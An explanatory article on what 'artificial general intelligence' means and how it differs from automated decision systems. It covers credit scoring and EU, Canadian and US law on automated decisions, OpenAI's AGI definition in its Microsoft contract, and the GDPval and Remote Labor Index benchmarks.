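# Artificial general intelligence: what the term means, why policy separates it from automated decision systems, and how near experts think it is

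## What "general", "narrow" and "automated decision" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all mental tasks. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, which does one task or a small set of tasks and nothing else. A chess program, for example, cannot summarise a letter. An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person, whatever technique it uses. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, and public offices use them to process benefit claims. A system can be an AGI, an automated decision system, both or neither, so automated decision systems are not an early stage of AGI, even though both are called "AI".

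### How AGI got its name

The earliest reported use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, feared that self-copying factories or a fully automated arms industry would push rival states into a race that none of them could risk losing. His "advanced artificial general intelligence" had to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle.

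Gubrud stressed replacement because, he argued, people had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War: they get tired, go home, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A machine that could stand in for them everywhere would remove that limit. His argument did not depend on the machine having an inner life, and he wrote that such systems need not be "conscious".

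The phrase then seems to have fallen out of use. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes its return in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, he and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of chapters on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because other people's AI was also real in its own way. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book came out as Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), though people in the field also date it to 2005 or 2006.

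In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, its editors, Pennachin and Goertzel, set their subject apart from almost everything their colleagues were doing. They called that work "narrow AI", meaning programs that each operate in one specialised area, such as playing chess, diagnosing illness, driving a car or proving theorems. Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up the word "narrow" from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. An AGI, on their account, would solve complex problems in many domains and would also govern itself, with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Gubrud's definition doesn't mention worries or feelings, so the two earliest definitions already differed on whether an AGI needs anything like a mental life.

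Pennachin and Goertzel disagreed with mainstream AI mostly about method. Much of the field assumed that solving narrow problems one at a time was also progress toward general intelligence. They thought this was only partly true, because the best way to build one mental faculty in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a complete mind. They pointed out that the field had programs good at chess and others good at verifying theorems in particular kinds of logic, but none good at logical and mathematical reasoning in general. They also wanted a system that learns from its surroundings and from teachers, and that gets better at unfamiliar kinds of problems as it encounters more of them.

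This ambition was not new, since AI research began with the goal of building a thinking machine. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2007) writes that mainstream researchers turned to special-purpose work in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem was so difficult. According to Wang, many in the field see AGI as simply the original "AI", with a G added to distinguish it from the special-purpose work that had taken over the name.

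By the early 2000s the old goal had a bad reputation. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that colleagues treated it like a perpetual motion machine. About 40 researchers came to a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. In Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said he realised at the workshop how many people had been working on such projects in secret for fear of damaging their careers or standing. Yearly conferences followed from 2008. Goertzel kept them open to every approach, and he acknowledged that one of his main aims had been to attract money and collaborators for his own work. So the term was used to attract support as well as to describe a goal. That probably helps to explain why it has never had a single definition, since a loose term can attract people who disagree about what it means.

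"General" has several meanings. Critics sometimes take it to mean that a machine could solve every problem, but Wang says no AGI project has ever proposed this. In 2007, he and Goertzel claimed only that an AGI "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Many people now take it to mean that an AGI can solve whatever problems humans can. Some theorists prefer a mathematical definition, that an AGI can solve whatever a computer could in principle solve. Wang's own project aims for a system that can *try* any problem that someone can state to it, even if it can't solve it.

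Generality is a matter of degree, and humans are a slightly awkward standard for it because they are not fully general themselves. Pennachin and Goertzel noted that much of human intelligence is specialised for vision, movement and social life, and that people use slow tools such as mathematics for problems outside those areas.

### Strong AI, superintelligence and general-purpose AI

Writers often use three other terms as if they meant AGI. One of them, "strong AI", comes from the philosopher John Searle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives his formulation of it as the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and so literally understands things. Weak AI is the more modest claim that the computer is a useful tool for studying the mind.

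Searle thought strong AI was false. In his thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The replies look fluent, but the person understands none of them, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. Even if he was right, a machine could still do every job that a human mind can do, and Gubrud would have called it an AGI. Conversely, if a simple program somehow understood one small thing, strong AI would be true of it, but AGI would be no closer.

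Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel came to call AGI. Goertzel rejected the phrase partly because Searle had already used it in a different sense. He also objected that it implies existing systems are "weak", a poor description of the chess computer Deep Blue.

Superintelligence is defined by its level of ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) described it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. An AGI in the usual sense only has to match people, but the gap between the two may be small. Gubrud thought that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because it would not get tired, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling.

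That argument is about what would follow from AGI, and it doesn't justify treating AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, though people do. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, equates "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" and adds strong AI as another synonym. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026), Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who now talk of AGI either mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious. Musser uses two examples to separate level of ability from breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate.

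A general-purpose AI model can do many distinct tasks and be built into many products. The term is a legal category in the European Union's AI Act, and a model can qualify even if it falls well short of human ability. Writers may not keep these terms distinct. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and found that people often use the newer ones interchangeably.

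### What a system can do, and what people do with its output

Unlike the terms so far, which describe how many things a system can do, how well it does them, and whether it has a mind, "automated decision" describes what people do with a system's output. Aspen Digital, a policy organisation that publishes a handbook of legal definitions of AI for lawmakers, makes a similar distinction. It groups the definitions into families, and the one for automated decision systems is based on their effect on decisions, without reference to technical capability.

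After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, lawmakers had to revise definitions that listed what AI systems can do, because the new systems did things those lists didn't cover. Definitions based on decisions needed no update because they didn't mention any technique.

Breadth and use therefore vary independently, and every combination exists.

| | People use the output to decide something about a person | The output decides nothing about anyone |
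|---|---|---|
| **Narrow system** | A credit score | A chess engine |
| **Broad system** | A language model that rejects job applicants | A chatbot that drafts letters |

How clever a system is doesn't show how much it affects people. A chess engine and a credit score are equally narrow. The engine is much more impressive, since it beats every human at chess, but nobody's mortgage depends on it. A credit score only ranks borrowers, yet a lender may refuse someone a loan because of it.

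In the lower row, the same model can sit in both cells. An employer who uses a chatbot to draft letters could turn it into an automated decision system within hours by connecting it to the inbox for job applications and telling it to reject unsuitable candidates. The model itself would not change. Moving from the upper row to the lower one requires building another system, because a credit-scoring system can't write letters, however it is used.

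The line between the columns is not sharp. An official who decides to refuse a claim and asks a chatbot to word the refusal has made the decision, but if the official asks the chatbot to reply to the claim and sends whatever it writes, the chatbot has more or less decided. This shift is harder to foresee with general-purpose models. Aspen Digital compares the change from older AI to these models with the difference between a calculator and a computer, because the wider the range of possible outputs, the less a developer can predict about how customers will use the product. The maker of a language model, unlike the maker of a credit score, mostly does not know which column its product belongs in.

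### Systems that are neither narrow nor agreed to be AGI

The lower row of the table is labelled "broad" rather than "AGI" so that it can include language models without assuming they are AGI. When Pennachin and Goertzel wrote, dividing AI into narrow systems, which existed, and general systems, which did not, left out very little. Language models don't fit that division. They draft contracts, write software and explain chemistry, so they are plainly not narrow, but there is no agreement that they are AGI.

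Agüera y Arcas thinks that they are. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because the models of the day could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. A language model does have a single training task, predicting the next word, just as a chess engine has one. But Agüera y Arcas regards that task as special, since doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, and the things one can then ask of the model become open-ended. If he is right, breadth came from one narrow task pursued very far, which is not the route that Pennachin and Goertzel favoured. (They did allow that AGI might come from methods unrelated to any in their book.)

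Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person and would have read less, yet it would learn and reason better. The two men could agree on what today's models do and still disagree, because one judges by the range of tasks and the other by how much it takes to learn them. Wang concludes that, without a shared definition, any announcement that AGI has been achieved is a personal opinion, and so is any prediction that it will arrive in a given year. That seems right for an announcement alone, but once a speaker names a definition and a test, other people can check the claim.

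Such checks usually involve a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. They also involve a harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during the test. A model may do much better in one harness than in another, so a score should be reported with the names of both the benchmark and the harness. A panellist at the World Science Festival argued that the harness is really symbolic AI, the classical kind that works by explicit rules, because it relies on things like loops, conditionals and Python interpreters.

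## A current automated decision system: the credit score

A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt. Agencies such as SCHUFA in Germany calculate scores, and lenders use them to decide on loans, cards and phone contracts. The method assumes that a person will probably behave as others with similar characteristics have behaved, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender needs very little software to turn that assumption into a decision, as an invented example shows.

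### From past records to a refusal letter

The lender starts with a table of its past borrowers, one row for each. One column holds the number of payments the borrower missed in the year before applying, and another holds the share of their credit limit they were using. The last column holds a 1 if the borrower later defaulted, which this lender defines as falling 90 days behind within two years, and a 0 if not.

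An analyst then fits a formula to the table. The usual method, logistic regression, works with the odds of default, meaning the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. It uses the logarithm of the odds because a logarithm can take any value, so a weighted sum of the columns never produces an impossible probability such as 130%. Software searches for the weights that make the recorded defaults and repayments most probable. Suppose it finds these:

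log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.8 × missed payments + 1.5 × share of credit limit used

Marta applies for a loan. She has missed one payment and uses 60% of her credit limit, so her log-odds of default are −3.0 + 0.8 + 0.9 = −1.3. Her probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), or 21.4%. Jonas has also missed one payment but uses 50% of his limit, so his log-odds are −1.45 and his probability of default is 19.0%.

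The lender still needs a cut-off to turn each number into a decision, and the formula doesn't supply one. If the lender earns €500 on a repaid loan and loses €2,000 on a default, it breaks even when the chance of default is 20% (0.8 × 500 = 0.2 × 2,000), so it refuses everyone above 20%. Jonas gets the loan, but Marta gets a refusal letter that gives "high use of available credit" as the reason. If the lender earned more on each repaid loan, it could raise the cut-off enough to approve Marta, although nothing about her had changed.

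The lender's whole policy can be written in a few lines. Applicants with no missed payments always get a loan, even if they have used their whole limit (18.2%). Those with one missed payment get it if they use less than about 54% of their limit. Those with two get it only if they use less than 1%, and those with three never do. Real scoring systems have more columns, and some lenders use machine-learning methods whose results nobody could write out like this, but these systems also turn records into a probability, compare it with a cut-off and issue a letter based on the result.

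### What the formula leaves out

Suppose Marta missed her payment because she was in hospital, and she starts a better-paid job on Monday. A loan officer could take both facts into account. The formula has no column for either, so its estimate of her probability of default stays at 21.4% whatever she writes in a covering letter. It also has no column for the size of the loan, so it can't show whether a smaller loan would be safer. The analyst fitted it only to estimate the probability of default, and it uses only two numbers to do that.

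The software also doesn't check whether those numbers make sense, unless a programmer has added a rule against impossible entries. If a clerk types 60 instead of 0.60, Marta's log-odds come out at 87.8 and her probability of default rounds to 100%. A person would notice that something had gone wrong, but without such a rule the software just issues the refusal.

### How scoring systems fail, and how to measure it

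A lender can leave ethnicity out of its data and still treat ethnic groups differently, because another column may act as a proxy for it. Postcode is the classic example, since people of different backgrounds often live in different districts. An analyst can look for proxies by trying to predict the protected trait from the other columns. If the prediction works well, the analyst can then compare approval rates. If the lender approves 60% of one group and 42% of another, the ratio is 0.70, below the four-fifths mark that US agencies have used since 1978 as a rough warning sign in hiring.

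Both checks need data on the protected trait, which lenders often don't have. German law addresses the postcode problem more directly. Among other conditions, it forbids lenders to use a score calculated from address data alone, and it requires that the person be told if address data are used at all. But the ban is easy to satisfy, because a score can include a few other variables and still give the address most of the weight.

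A credit score can also fail by making more mistakes about one group than about another. The mistake that matters to applicants is the refusal of someone who would have repaid. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 100 people in group A and 200 in group B would default if they got a loan. The system refuses half of the future defaulters in each group, and 40% of the people it refuses in each group would have defaulted. Although these two rates are the same for both groups, the system refuses 125 people in group A, of whom 75 would have repaid, and 250 in group B, of whom 150 would have repaid. A reliable payer therefore has about an 8% chance of refusal in group A (75 in 900) and about a 19% chance in group B (150 in 800).

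The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when groups default at different rates, an imperfect score cannot make all of these measures equal across the groups at once. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and more data won't settle the question.

In practice the lender doesn't know the figures 75 and 150, because it doesn't normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can find out by lending to a small random sample of them, but it loses money when some default. Usually it estimates from the borrowers it accepted, even though its selection process makes them different from the people it refused.

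Scores also become less accurate as applicants and the economy change. The population stability index is a common measure of how much the applicants have changed. The analyst sorts applicants into bands, multiplies the change in each band's share by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and adds up the results. If 30% of applicants used more than half their credit limit when the analyst fitted the formula and 50% do now, the index is 0.17. By convention, lenders look more closely when the index passes 0.1 and consider rebuilding the model when it passes 0.25.

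The index detects only changes in who applies. In a recession, people with the same payment history and card use as before may default more often, and the index would stay at zero. To detect that, the lender has to compare predictions with outcomes, for example by checking whether about 19% of the people with Jonas's score defaulted. This lender has to wait two years to do this because of how it defines a default.

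The remaining failure is that staff may accept the score without question. Many lenders give an employee the final decision, but this protects applicants only if the employee sometimes disagrees with the score. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which staff depart from the system's recommendation. A low rate is ambiguous, because staff may be agreeing with a score that is usually right. Lenders can learn more by adding some files with deliberately wrong scores, such as 60 in place of 0.60, and counting how many errors the staff catch.

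### The SCHUFA case

The legal outcome of the SCHUFA case depended on lenders' usual practice. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

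OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. The Wiesbaden court asked whether SCHUFA was already making such a decision when it calculated a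 score that a lender would then draw on "strongly".

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision under the GDPR. It checked three conditions. The calculation was plainly automated. It also had a significant effect, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse loans to consumers with insufficient scores in almost all cases. The third condition, that there be a "decision", was harder to apply to a probability. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble allows a decision to include "a measure", and the judges thought the concept broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.

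They also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

Under the ruling, whether calculating a credit score counts as a decision depends on what lenders do with the score, so SCHUFA can't tell by examining its own software. If a lender treats the score as one item among many, the calculation may not count. The CJEU did not say how heavily a lender must rely on the score. The calculation clearly counts if a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but it is unclear whether it counts if the bank refuses 70% of them.

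When a score counts as a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies, even if the person scored doesn't object. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided an exception, because the German rules covered using scores but not producing them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

### How much a company must explain

The SCHUFA ruling gave people like OQ a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a score, but it did not settle how much information that meant, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The CJEU answered that question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The contract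 would have cost €10 a month, according to a summary by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary, reports that the refusal puzzled the customer because her credit score was good.

The CJEU held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand and challenge the result. The Data Protection Hub's case note on Dun & Bradstreet Austria describes this as a right to an explanation in place of the algorithm. Sending Marta the formula would not be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much different data would have changed the outcome. Marta, for example, could be told that she would have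 got the loan if she had been using 54% of her limit instead of 60%.

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret can't simply withhold it, as SCHUFA did. It must take the matter to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

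### Article 22 in late 2026

Article 22 still reads as it did when the CJEU interpreted it, but it may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws (Mondaq, *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*). The Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The conditions were close to the existing exceptions, but EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

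A lender that relies on the contract exception has to show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract. A critic can object that a loan officer could have decided instead, but the Commission's proposed wording would also rule out that objection. This could matter more for applicants like Marta than the change from a right to a list, because an online lender would most naturally use the contract exception.

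Member states accepted only part of this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, because it appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22. The Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (April 2026) confirmed that the next draft kept the prohibition. But the draft's preamble still said that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

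The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* covers the position on personal data, research and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22. The European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Once it has, the two must agree on a text. Until they do, the existing Article 22 and both judgments apply. The EU AI Act separately lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but its duties for that use don't start until December 2027.

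### Canada, the United States and California

Lawmakers elsewhere have drawn the boundary differently. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers any technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgement. It lists techniques from simple rules and regression to neural networks only as examples. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The level depends on how seriously the decisions could affect people's rights, health or economic interests, how long the effects would last, and whether they would be reversible. One question is whether the algorithm is hard to explain, which concerns accountability rather than how much the system can do.

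Members of the US Congress have introduced versions of an Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019, but none has become law. The later versions define an automated decision system as any system, software or process whose computed result serves as a basis for a decision or judgement. This definition is broad enough to include a spreadsheet, but the bills concentrate on "critical decisions", which have a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's life in areas such as credit, housing, work, education and health care.

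California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology. They apply to significant decisions, including those on lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and businesses already using the technology for such decisions must comply from January 2027. The definition covers technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Having an employee click "approve" doesn't take a system outside the rules, because the employee must know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

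Marta's application shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a loan officer reads her score, glances at her file and refuses her. If a Canadian federal department ran the lending programme, the directive would apply, because the score assisted the officer. The US bills would cover it too, provided the lender was large enough, since the score was a basis for the refusal. Under the California definition, the result would depend on whether the glance amounted to a real review. Under Article 22, it would depend on whether the lender drew strongly on the score. (California also exempts much of the data that federal financial and credit-reporting laws already cover, so an ordinary credit score may escape its rules anyway.)

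The remedies differ as well.

| | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR** | When the company obtains the data | Meaningful information about the logic, on request | On request, if the company relies on a contract or consent | A right to contest the decision in the same cases |
| **Canada's directive** | Before the decision | After the decision, in more detail at higher impact levels | A human makes the final decision at the two highest levels | The department must tell people how to challenge the decision |
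| **US bills** | Companies assess whether they give it | Companies assess how well they give it | Companies assess whether people can opt out | Companies assess whether people can contest or correct a decision |
| **California's rules** | Before use | The logic and the outcome, on request | A right to opt out, with exceptions | A business can offer an appeal to a human in place of the opt-out |

The US bills offer individuals the least. They would require companies to study their systems, try to reduce serious harms and report to the Federal Trade Commission, but they would give Marta little that she could demand. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would help her more, because it already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, whether a clerk or a computer turned them down.

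None of these definitions sets a minimum level of ability. If Marta's lender replaced its two-column formula with a large language model that read her bank statements and covering letter, whether the definitions covered the new system would still depend on what the decision is about, how seriously it affects her, and how much of it a person really makes. The new system might handle the hospital stay better, but a refusal would be harder to explain to her.

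## AGI defined by paid work: OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI entirely by ability, which it measures against paid work. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Gubrud's, this definition is about replacing people.

### What the charter leaves open

"Economically valuable work" most naturally means work that somebody pays for. Childcare then counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does. Physical work seems to count too, since the charter makes no exception for it. If so, a system that can't control a robot would have trouble qualifying. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI has also publicly defined AGI as a system that does most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. That version leaves out much of what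 builders and cleaners do, and a system would only have to match people, not outperform them.

The charter doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform. Most adults have never drafted a commercial contract, so a language model could draft one better than the average adult and still do worse than an experienced lawyer. "Highly autonomous" is just as vague, since it could refer to how long a system works before someone has to step in or to the share of jobs it finishes without help.

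The meaning of "most" depends on the unit used to measure work. In an invented town, for example, 100 workers all work the same hours, and a machine outperforms people only at desk jobs.

| Occupation | Workers | Yearly wage | Total wages | Does the machine outperform them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 40 | €20,000 | €800,000 | No |
| Builders | 20 | €30,000 | €600,000 | No |
| Accountants | 25 | €50,000 | €1,250,000 | Yes |
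| Programmers | 15 | €80,000 | €1,200,000 | Yes |

The accountants and programmers work 40% of the town's hours, so the machine is not an AGI if work is measured by hours. But they earn €2.45 million of the €3.85 million wage bill, or 64%, so it is one if work is measured by wages. Counting occupations gives a tie, two out of four, or a majority, three out of five, if the town's statisticians count bookkeepers and auditors separately. If the town leaves out carers and builders because their work is physical, the machine scores 100%.

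### When the definition carried money

These ambiguities mattered little until 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI under a contract that depended on the definition of AGI. The agreement became public as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, and it defines AGI in almost the same words as the charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, as the software developer Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

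Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had achieved AGI. Fortune reports that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. OpenAI could have picked whichever reading of "most" suited it. The Reuters commentary *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called it "almost inevitable" that a theoretical debate would turn into a contractual dispute.

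A later agreement, from 2023, which the companies had not disclosed, apparently gave Microsoft some protection. The news site The Information saw documents about it that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit requirement as an addition to the work-based test, so a narrow product that sold very well would not have qualified.

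The $100 billion figure came from a financing deal, so if the investors had negotiated a lower cap on their profits, the same machine could have counted as AGI sooner. The threshold did have a practical advantage, because it is easier to estimate profits than to establish whether a machine outperforms people at most work. It also made AGI a distant prospect under this definition, since OpenAI did not then expect its first annual profit until 2029.

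Under a new agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft on 28 October 2025, OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would apply. Microsoft would also lose less if AGI were declared, because it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

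In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, a joint statement posted by Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. OpenAI and Microsoft then amended their agreement again, and the terms they both published on 27 April are now in force (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026).

| | Agreement of October 2025 | Agreement of April 2026 |
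|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft's licence to models and products** | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| **OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft** | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever the technology does |
| **Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods** | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
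| **Cloud services** | Access for developers only through Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Products ship first on Azure, with some exceptions, but OpenAI can use any cloud |

The payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* likewise concludes that declaring AGI no longer means anything. That seems right for the licence and the payments, since OpenAI's 2026 statements that AGI has arrived do not end either of them. But the April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so the published terms don't show whether a verified declaration would still end Microsoft's access to the research methods before 2030.

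The sums involved explain why both companies might want certainty, rather than have the money depend on how a panel interpreted the word "most". OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* reports that Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in its 2026 financial year, including both cloud services and the revenue share.

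### GDPval: single pieces of office work

Nobody has tested a system against the whole economy, but OpenAI has built a benchmark for part of it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) specifies which work counts and which humans a system must outperform, details the charter leaves open. It uses wages to measure economic value, taking the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages from each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. The benchmark excludes physical tasks and compares systems with professionals who have an average of 14 years' experience.

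These professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The published results cover 220 of these tasks, which take an expert a median of five hours. Other experts in the same occupation ranked the human's work against the model's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect; for example, xAI's model Grok occasionally used its own name in its work. Two experts grading the same work agreed only 71% of the time.

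Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as the expert's or better. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, up from 12.5% for the older GPT-4o. The scores of OpenAI's models had been rising roughly in a straight line, so these 2025 figures are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

A high win rate doesn't make a system highly autonomous. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the experts, but somebody has to find out which pieces are good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore estimated the time needed when an expert checks each piece and redoes the failures:

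expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

Because GPT-5 wins 39% of the time, the expert still does 61% of the work from scratch and also has to read everything the model produced. The speedup falls from 90 times to 1.12 times, which saves about 11% of the expert's time. This estimate somewhat understates GPT-5's usefulness, because many of its losing pieces were usable, though worse than the expert's. But it also leaves out the damage from rare disasters, and graders called about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic.

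### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is closer to the charter's requirement of autonomy. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, game development, product design, video and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files and must deliver the finished project. The median project took a human 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some cost more than $10,000.

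Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. They decide by majority vote whether it fulfils the brief at least as well and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, perhaps because most of the failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video delivered when the brief asked for eight minutes.

The best agent in 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues also added up what the freelancers had charged for the projects each agent completed. For Manus, the total was $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The two measures rank some agents differently, as hours and wages did in the invented town. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%), but the projects GPT-5 completed were worth more ($1,180 against $858).

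Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with a previous best of 4.17%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder both reported 16.1% for Fable 5. On either figure, Fable 5 failed more than five projects in six. The Center also used stronger harnesses for the new models, which may account for some of the improvement.

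### Why good pieces don't add up to a good project

In 2025, GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other. The scores differ partly because a client accepts or rejects a project as a whole. Suppose a project has ten parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9^10). The parts must also fit together. Some agents in the Remote Labor Index produced 3D views of a house that might each have been acceptable alone, but the house's appearance changed from one view to the next, so no client could use the set.

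A human freelancer would notice this and fix it. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. In GDPval, win rates also fell as tasks got longer, and GPT-5 did worse when researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length and it had to work out the missing context.

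But the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of work. GDPval has many documents and spreadsheets, whereas the Remote Labor Index has a lot of design, audio and video. Agents' few successes in the Index's 2025 results included report writing and code for interactive charts, which suggests that they would have done better on projects closer to GDPval's. To find out how much of the gap comes from project length and how much from the kind of work, someone would have to grade the same projects both whole and split into separate deliverables.

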